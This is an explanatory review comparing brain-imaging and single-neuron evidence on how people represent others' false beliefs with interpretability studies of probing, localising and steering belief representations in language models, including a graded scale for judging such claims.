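Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, had 25 people read short stories in a brain scanner. In some stories, a character acted on a false belief. In others, readers had to infer a hidden physical process, such as rusting. In 22 of them, part of the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responded more to the belief stories.

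In the first experiment, only the belief stories involved a false representation, so a second experiment compared them with stories about outdated photographs and maps. In seven people who took part in both experiments, the region's signal rose 1.6% above baseline for false beliefs and 0.7% for false photographs. People took slightly longer to answer the photograph questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. The presence of a person doesn't explain it either, because the region responded no more to physical descriptions of people than to descriptions of objects.

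The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, in the upper middle part of the frontal lobes, also responds consistently when people represent others' beliefs, according to the meta-analysis *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*. But it seems less specific to beliefs. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* describes an experiment in which the medial prefrontal cortex responded as much to stories about appearance or bodily sensations as to stories about thoughts. Saxe notes in *Theory of mind neural basis* (2009) that studies of brain damage and magnetic stimulation implicate the same network as imaging, so the evidence is not purely correlational.

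### How specific is the right TPJ?

*Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* (Mitchell, 2008) tested 20 people on the belief and photograph stories and on a simple attention task. In the attention task, an arrow pointed to one of two boxes, and an asterisk appeared in that box 75% of the time. The part of the right TPJ that responded more to belief stories than to photograph stories also responded more when the asterisk appeared in the other box, although the task didn't involve anyone else's beliefs. Mitchell concluded that the region is not selective for theory of mind.

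Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, repeated Mitchell's comparison with voxels about one-fourteenth the volume. When they averaged over the whole region, they got the same result as Mitchell. But only 2% of the active voxels responded to both tasks, and the peaks for the two tasks were 6 to 10 millimetres apart. Scholz and colleagues concluded that two neighbouring regions had blurred together in the earlier images. The true overlap may be larger than 2%, because the attention effect was weak and a voxel had to pass a strict threshold on both tasks to count as overlap.

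Attention alone also doesn't easily explain the photograph result. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* points out that people have to turn their attention away from the current facts in both kinds of story, so both should produce the same response.

The photograph stories are not a perfect match for the belief stories, though. In an example from *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, Julia is wrong about where an ice cream van is now, because she thinks it is at the lake when it has gone to the town hall. An old photograph of the van still correctly shows where it was. Part of the stronger response to beliefs could therefore come from a conflict between two views of the present. Misleading signs and maps are a better comparison, and Scholz and colleagues cite earlier work in which the right TPJ also responded more to false beliefs than to these.

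### Recording single neurons

Imaging can't show what individual neurons do. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) recorded 212 neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of 11 patients, who were awake during surgery to implant electrodes for tremor and other movement disorders. The patients listened to short stories and answered questions about them.

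In one story, the patient and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and the patient moves the jar to a cupboard. The question is where Tom thinks the jar is. In a matching story, they photograph the jar before the patient moves it, and the question is where the jar is in the picture.

| Distinction | Neurons that carried it | Decoding accuracy from those neurons | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's belief or a physical representation | 42 (20%) | 83% | 50% |
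| False or true belief | 49 (23%) | 78% | 50% |

Only about five neurons would pass the statistical threshold by chance. The accuracies are for the selected neurons combined, so a typical neuron in the area carries much less information.

Several controls make this evidence stronger than an ordinary decoding result. A decoder trained to separate false from true beliefs scored 50%, or chance, at separating outdated from current physical representations. Only 11 of the 49 neurons also distinguished these representations, about as many as expected if the two properties were unrelated. In some stories, Tom left but watched the move through a window, so his belief was true. The decoder still reached 77%, which shows that it was not just detecting that Tom had left.

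Decoding accuracy was 72% when patients answered correctly and 56% when they were wrong. This links the activity to the answers, but the researchers didn't alter it, so they can't tell whether the answers depended on it. They later found that most of the recording sites lay behind the frontal area that imaging studies link to theory of mind, so the imaging and the recordings may reflect the activity of different groups of neurons.

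When Jamali, Williams and Cai made a similar comparison of true and false beliefs in language models, decoding accuracy reached 81% in Falcon-40B. The similar scores support the claim that both systems carry information about whether a belief is true. They don't show that the information takes the same form. They also don't show that it is equally easy to decode, because the model's decoder had input from thousands of units and the human decoder had input from 49 neurons.

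### Language and theory of mind in the brain

The brain's language network consists mostly of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond more to sentences than to meaningless words. It shows no sign of reasoning about mental states itself, so it seems unlikely to be the counterpart of a language model's belief representations, even though language models learn mainly from text.

For *Differential tracking of linguistic vs. mental state content in naturalistic stimuli*, Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022) scanned 43 people while they listened to stories and dialogues, watched silent films and animations about characters with thoughts and feelings, or listened to an explanatory text without such characters. Activity in the theory-of-mind network followed mental-state content with or without words, but followed the explanatory text only weakly. Activity in the language network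 followed language more closely than wordless material, even when the language had no mental-state content. Paunov and colleagues conclude that language and theory of mind rely on separate networks.

Brain damage provides causal evidence for this separation. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) notes that people with injuries confined to the language areas can lose much of their language and keep most of their theory of mind. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) describes the language system as exporting what it extracts from a text to the right TPJ and the rest of the theory-of-mind network.

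The boundary is less clear in the right hemisphere, where *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network* reports some overlap between areas for theory of mind and areas for word meaning. This overlap may occur because every theory-of-mind task involves understanding meaning, or it may occur because the stories that researchers use to study meaning often involve people.

Even if a language model resembles the brain's language network, it doesn't necessarily resemble the part of the brain that reasons about beliefs.

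### Applying brain localisers to models

The exact position of a brain region varies from person to person, so neuroscientists find it with a localiser, a short test that compares responses to two sets of stimuli. AlKhamissi's group, based mainly at EPFL in Switzerland, used the same tests on language models.

To find language units, they ran each model on 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and recorded every unit in the residual stream after every layer. For each unit they calculated

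t = (m_S − m_N) / √(v_S/n_S + v_N/n_N)

where m is the unit's average value, v its variance and n the number of texts, for sentences (S) and non-words (N). A high t means that the unit is reliably more active for sentences. They kept the 1% of units with the highest values, which is 1,310 of the 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Removing these units damaged language in all ten models tested. It lowered Mistral-7B's average score on three language benchmarks from 76% to 45%, while removing the same number of random units lowered it only to 75%. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the damaged model repeated "fool". This is good evidence that the units are specialised for language. But a model that can't read a story can't answer questions about it either, so the experiment couldn't reveal a separation between language and theory of mind like the one in people with brain damage.

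For theory of mind, the researchers compared ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories and again removed the top 1% of units. They tested ten models on questions from ToMi and found signs of specialised units in four. The table gives accuracy for those four and four others.

| Model | False belief, intact | False belief, without theory-of-mind units | False belief, without random units | True belief, intact |
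|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 76.6% | 75.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6% | 49.4% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8% | 62.8% | 72.9% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8% | 93.5% | 92.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% | 59.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 16.9% | 92.8% |

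In the top four rows, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores by 5 to 12 points more than removing random units did. Accuracy on true-belief questions changed by less than four points, so the models hadn't simply become worse at reading the stories.

AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that such units may be rarer or harder to find in other models, but they did not test either explanation. The scores suggest simpler explanations. Llama-3.2-3B answered almost every question with the object's current location, so it had little ability to track false beliefs, and removing units could do little damage to that ability. Qwen2.5-7B often gave the old location even when the character had seen the object being moved. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing random units did far more harm than removing the selected ones, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Phi-3.5-mini's answers shifted towards the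 current location whichever units the researchers removed.

The selection is also less reliable for theory of mind than for language. The procedure always selects 1% of a model's units, even if none of them responds more strongly to beliefs. With ten stories of each kind, about one unit in a hundred would have a t-value above 2.5 by chance. Brain imaging has some protection against such chance results when neighbouring voxels form a cluster in roughly the same place in most people, but the units in an ordinary transformer have no comparable layout.

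Later results further weaken the case for specialisation in language models. Jamaa and colleagues found no specific effect using equally few stories, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found only a small one using many more. Specialisation for beliefs is therefore much better supported in people than in language models.

### Whether the computations are alike

The clearest evidence on computation in models suggests that they do not closely match the brain. Sahin and colleagues fitted directions in Qwen2.5-14B on outdated photographs, and these directions also steered the model's answers about beliefs. In the human neurons, however, a decoder for false beliefs failed completely on outdated physical representations.

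The signals also seem to differ in content. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 imaging study in which activity patterns in the right TPJ reflected which situation a person had in mind, whether or not the person was right. The divergence heads in Qwen instead signal that a belief is out of date, without carrying the answer.

These differences are inconclusive because the researchers compared only particular parts of each system. Other components of Qwen carry the believed location, and other brain areas may detect that a belief is outdated. fMRI is also too slow to follow the individual steps of an inference, so nobody has identified a human counterpart to the sequence of lookbacks that Prakash et al. traced in Llama.

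Researchers could give people and models the same stories and disrupt parts of each system. Suppose that magnetic stimulation of the right TPJ impaired answers about Tom's belief but not answers about the photograph, while removing Qwen's divergence heads impaired both kinds of answer. Qwen would then use a shared mechanism for beliefs and photographs where the brain does not.

### Predicting brain activity from a model

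Another approach is to predict brain responses directly from a model's activations. People and the model read the same texts, and the researcher fits a weighted sum of the activations x to the response y of a voxel or region, choosing w and b to minimise

Σ (y − w·x − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to texts not used in the fitting.

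AlKhamissi's group compared how well language units and random units in language models predict responses in the human language network. When they used only about 0.03% of a model's units, the language units predicted brain responses better than random ones. With 1%, there was no reliable difference. Yet removing those language units had ruined the models' language, while removing random ones had mostly done little. A set of units can therefore predict brain activity well even if the model hardly depends on it.

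A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that used model activations to predict brain responses during reasoning about mental states, though it could have missed some. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) concerns responses to language in general. A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is closer to the subject, but it related brain activity to labels from an automatic tagger rather than to a model's activations. The tagger marked conversational sentences that involved mental states, and these sentences activated areas including the left temporoparietal junction and left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex.

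If someone did predict the right TPJ's response well from the model's activations, that would show that the activations contain information that varies with the response, but this information could be very simple. A feature equal to 1 for belief stories and 0 for photograph stories would reproduce the average difference that Saxe and Kanwisher measured, without containing anything about what a character believes. The presence of the word "thinks" might be enough to produce such a feature.

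A more demanding test would use only belief stories with closely matched wording, and would vary what the character saw, what is true and what she believes. Researchers would start with a baseline that predicts brain responses from the words and from simple facts about the story, then add the activations that they think represent her belief:

gain = R²(baseline and belief activations) − R²(baseline)

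Here R² is the share of the variation in brain responses to new stories that the prediction explains. If the gain in R² appeared in the right TPJ but not in the language network, it would be good evidence that the model and the right TPJ carry similar information about beliefs. It would not show that they compute that information in the same way, because any two systems that answer these questions correctly must represent the believed location somewhere.

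The photograph stories could then help rule out some accounts of the computation. If Qwen's divergence signal corresponded to activity in the right TPJ, a predictor fitted to that signal on belief stories should predict an equally strong response to outdated photographs. In people, the right TPJ responds less than half as strongly to photograph stories as to belief stories.

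## Judging whether the evidence shows mental-state tracking

When a model answers that Noor expects oat milk, we can ask whether its activations represent her belief that the pitcher contains oat milk and, separately, whether any of that activity is a belief of the model's own. A novelist's index card can record that a character is mistaken without believing anything, and a model could have beliefs about milk without tracking Noor's.

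### Four standards

Philosophers have mostly studied whether models have beliefs of their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The last column below adapts them to a character's beliefs, which the paper does not do.

| Standard | The model's own belief | The model's representation of Noor's belief |
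|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly true on topics where the model should know the truth | Matches what Noor believes, even when she is wrong |
| Coherence | Consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | The same however the text describes her situation |
| Uniformity | One decoding method works across subjects | One decoding method works across characters, topics and ways of learning something |
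| Use | The model relies on it as one would rely on a belief | The model relies on it to predict what Noor says and does, but not to state the facts |

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single standard is enough. Other researchers' earlier probes had separated true from false statements about common facts with over 80% accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. Coherence alone is also too easy to satisfy, because a probe for "true and easy to verify online" could be almost as consistent as a probe for truth.

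Negation is even harder with a character's beliefs, because "not" can negate either the belief or its content. In the restaurant stories that Prakash et al. used, Carla has no belief about what is in the bottle, so "Carla believes the bottle contains beer" and "Carla believes the bottle does not contain beer" are both false. A probe that reversed its output at the word "not" would get one of them wrong. BigToM can't test this, because Noor always has a belief about the milk.

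Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criterion that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting. In this case, the model must be able to be wrong about what Noor believes, which is different from Noor being wrong about the milk. If a probe shows that the model has misjudged her belief, the model's answer should be wrong in the same way. Researchers can't check this if they discard the stories a model gets wrong, as Prakash et al. did.

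### Applying the standards to one probe

The best probe for the protagonist's beliefs that Zhu and colleagues fitted to Mistral-7B was 78.3% accurate, only slightly better than the 75% a probe could reach from two simpler cues.

Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the belief representations they found stay consistent when the text is reworded. In other models, Bortoletto and colleagues found that probe accuracy usually fell when the prompt specified the time more clearly, which is a bad sign for the claim that those models track mental states.

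The evidence partly meets the uniformity criterion. The same attention heads were informative on a second dataset, ToMi, but the probe directions were only moderately similar across the two datasets. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a changed direction as a different decoding method.

The probe evidence is weakest on whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Steering Mistral along the protagonist directions barely changed its answers, and it got both versions right in 29 stories instead of 31. Zhu and colleagues therefore found information about Noor's belief, but this direction has not been shown to work as a representation of that belief.

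The routers that Steele and colleagues found show almost the opposite pattern, with strong evidence of use but only a narrow test of uniformity. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B eliminated the model's correct answers about beliefs. The test of uniformity is narrow because the texts state the belief outright and are about simple properties such as color.

To study models' own beliefs, Mendozza and Søgaard applied all four standards to representations of truth. They report strong accuracy, reliable effects from steering, moderate coherence, and truth directions that work across subjects when the training data are diverse. They conclude that models can have beliefs under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also consider whether models have dispositions to act. Neither approach settles whether a model tracks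 Noor's beliefs.

### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu and colleagues describe three things people may mean when they say a model "has" theory of mind. They may mean that it matches people's answers, or that it computes those answers the way people do. The third, stronger claim is that the model uses a theory of how mental states cause actions to work backwards from actions to mental states.

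Hu and colleagues recommend testing how a model computes its answers. They compare judging it by its answers alone to judging a program that solves multiplication problems by looking up the answers in a table. Each time the program fails, its owner adds the missing answer, so its scores keep rising but it never learns to multiply. Something similar can happen when a company trains a model on test questions the model previously failed. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that no longer change, preferably open ones.

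Matching human computation is a difficult standard, though, because psychologists disagree about how people understand other minds. People may use a theory of mental states, simulate the other person's decisions with their own decision-making, or read some mental states directly from visible behaviour. Hu and colleagues add that interpretability is no "cure-all", because researchers still have to decide what would count as a belief or a relevant circuit. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that internal evidence needs support from behaviour.

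For most purposes, it is more useful to ask whether the computation would still give the right answer in a new kind of story than whether it resembles what people do. Similarity to people matters only for claims about human-like theory of mind. Behavioural tests can show that the computation gave the right answer in the cases tried. Internal evidence can help explain why it did, and therefore where it is likely to fail.

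### Four interpretations

**A working theory of mind.** Supporters of this view can define theory of mind functionally, as working out what someone believes from what she perceived, keeping that belief separate from the facts, and using it to make predictions. Training on next-word prediction doesn't rule out this ability. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth because it is useful. Models may also fail some tests for reasons unrelated to beliefs, as the errors with transparent containers suggested.

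The best internal evidence that language models track mental states is that researchers can predict how swapping activations will change an answer. But Prakash et al., Sahin and colleagues, and Steele and colleagues traced mechanisms that start from what a character perceived or what the text says she believes. Hu and colleagues describe theory of mind mainly as inferring mental states from actions, and none of those three groups traced that inference.

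A model can pass a simple false-belief test with little more than general bookkeeping, which means keeping an old value separate from a new one and retrieving the right one. This view explains why Sahin and colleagues could change belief answers with a direction taken from outdated photographs, and why belief and reality share a slot in the models that Steele and colleagues studied. It also requires only machinery that the model would need for other texts.

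Bookkeeping explains how the model retrieves a belief better than how it forms one, because the model must first infer what Noor missed and keep track of who believes what. If general-purpose mechanisms did all this reliably, calling them bookkeeping would not be a reason to deny that the model tracks beliefs.

On the cues-and-templates view, models succeed because the stories contain enough hints. Hu and colleagues give an example in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Narrow probe scores and sensitivity to wording fit this view well.

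Reliance on cues explains less well the results of experiments that randomise the order of events or produce an answer belonging to neither story. But failure on an altered story doesn't prove that a model was relying on cues. People also do worse when the container is transparent, although models do worse still. Some altered stories also contain misleading hints. For example, one introduces a false label with "Yet, confusingly", which suggests that someone will be confused.

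**Human theory of mind may also rely on general processes.** If it depends partly on attention, memory and simulation, it would be unfair to dismiss a model's theory of mind because it shares processes with other tasks. Mitchell's finding that part of the right temporoparietal junction also responds to shifts of attention supports this argument, although Scholz and colleagues attributed the overlap to blurring in the brain images. Hu and colleagues allow that people may sometimes use lookup tables too.

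This is a good argument against requiring every part of the mechanism to be specific to minds. It doesn't strengthen the evidence about models, and it can't show that models and people share the same general processes.

### When steering creates its own mechanism

A push can change a model's answer by creating a pattern of activity that the model never produces by itself.

A small network, adapted from one in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), shows how this can happen. It has three hidden units and computes

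output = 2·h₂ + h₃

Unit h₁ carries the signal but doesn't affect the output. Unit h₂ is always 0 on normal inputs. Unit h₃ carries the signal to the output.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other input | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Original, with one direction copied from the other input | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The copied direction gives equal weight to h₁ and h₂. The swap produces exactly the expected output, but only because it activates h₂, which the network never uses on normal inputs. h₃ still has its original value. A researcher could therefore wrongly conclude from the output that they had found where the network keeps the signal.

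One check is to swap both units completely. Since h₂ is 0 for both inputs, the output then stays at 1 and the effect disappears. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a similar case in a language model choosing between two names. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure. The check isn't decisive, because patching a direction that the original researchers considered valid also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location. Other researchers argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

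Common interventions often produce unusual activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which normal activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of the point (r, 0) with the vertical position of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, at a distance of √2·r from the centre. Such an activation is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway.

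Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often interventions work through such pathways by planting some in four language models. The planted pathways stayed inactive on every normal prompt in the test. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", most of the successful swaps found by distributed alignment search worked mainly through them. The share was 81% to 100% for pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range.

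That is a concern for Steele and colleagues, who used the same search method. But Liu and Chen had deliberately added the pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on individual units leaving their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful swaps on a grammar task depended on this when the search had to avoid the directions most likely to be genuine. An ordinary search doesn't have to avoid them, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how many of Steele and colleagues' results are affected.

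Researchers often check whether the altered activations still look normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that in Gemma 3, the altered vectors had lengths between 0.91 and 1.10 times the originals, within the normal range of 0.90 to 1.11. The interventions also disturbed several word positions by similar amounts but affected the answer at only one, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. However, looking normal isn't sufficient, because in Liu and Chen's tests, two common distance measures were often worse than chance at detecting swaps that worked through a planted pathway.

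Liu and Chen instead keep each unit in later layers within the range it has when the model gives the same answer without intervention. If the answer changes back, it depended on abnormal activity. This test worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of units was abnormal.

In belief studies, the whole-vector swaps by Prakash et al. are less prone to this problem than steering is, because every inserted vector comes from a real run of the model. The combination of an inserted vector with the rest of the original story can still be unusual. A claim that the model uses a representation is most convincing when swaps and removals give consistent results and activity in later layers stays normal.

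### A belief that doesn't guide action

A model could represent a character's belief and use it to answer questions about that belief, but not use it to predict what the character should do. Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, report such a failure in four vision-language models, which process images as well as text.

The Relay Chain task takes place in a grid world where two agents hold levers that keep gates open for a traveller. A lever-holder should let go once she has seen the traveller cross. In some layouts, her lever is too far from the gate for her to see the crossing. The models view four to eight frames and answer whether she sees the crossing and whether she should release the lever.

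A linear probe predicted what the researchers call her belief with 78% to 94% accuracy. The researchers then steered the models in opposite directions and counted how many answers about one lever-holder differed between the two directions.

| Model | Belief direction, "Does she see it?" | Belief direction, "Should she release?" | Intention direction, "Should she release?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.3% | 0% | 0% |
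| Gemma-4-E4B | 33.3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 31.9% | 5.6% | 0% |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models represent the belief but fail to route it to the action. The last column is a serious problem for that conclusion, because steering along the direction for intention itself didn't change the action answer either. The experiment therefore lacks a working positive control for that question, and the method may be unable to change the answer whatever the model represents.

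The unsteered answers support the same conclusion. Before steering, all four models said in every story that both lever-holders should keep holding. The researchers argue that the answers were mixed before steering, but the variation came from questions about the traveller. If a model strongly prefers one answer, steering could change that answer's score considerably without changing the answer itself. Measuring the logits would show whether this happened.

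However, steering InternVL2.5 along a third direction, for knowledge, changed 15.3% of its answers about releasing the lever. The knowledge label depends only on whether the agent could see, so this result is evidence that perception and action are not completely disconnected in that model.

"Belief" also has an unusually narrow meaning here, since the label records only whether the agent saw the crossing. In Qwen2-VL, the best probe was already 100% accurate a quarter of the way through the episode, when the traveller had probably not crossed yet, so it may detect the distance between lever and gate or something in the wording of the statement. When the traveller crossed out of the lever-holder's sight, all four models wrongly said that the lever-holder had seen it, so they failed to use the probed information even on the question most closely related to it.

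Majumdar and colleagues also tried twelve prompts, including one that stated when to release the lever, and none produced reliable answers that depended on what the agent could see. Their study is good evidence that these models are bad at choosing the action. To show that the models represent the belief but don't use it to choose the action, they would need to find a direction that changes the action answer, and then show that the belief direction doesn't change it.

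### A graded scale of claims

"The model tracks beliefs" can mean anything from a successful probe to machinery used only for minds. The scale below separates these claims.

| Grade | Claim | Evidence required | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The activations contain information about the character's belief | A probe beats the best score possible from simpler cues, on new stories with true and false beliefs | Accuracy above 50%, or failure on shuffled labels |
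| Causally used | The model depends on that information for its answer | Swaps change answers as predicted, removal damages belief answers but not factual ones, and later layers behave normally | A push that raises false-belief accuracy |
| General across tasks | The same representation works for different characters, sources of information and questions | An intervention fitted on one task works on others without refitting, including predictions of actions | High scores on several benchmarks, or activity in the same heads |
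| Specific to minds | The model needs it for beliefs but not for similar non-mental records | Removal damages belief answers but not equally hard questions about photographs or maps, and removing another part does the reverse | Units that respond more strongly to belief stories |

A result applies only to the model and kind of belief that the researchers tested. Evidence that a model uses a stated belief about a cup's color doesn't show that it can infer a belief from a character's actions.

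The last grade, specificity, is also a different kind of claim from the others, because a model could fail it and still track what people believe. For example, a model could use one representation for every character and every kind of question, but use the same mechanism for outdated photographs.
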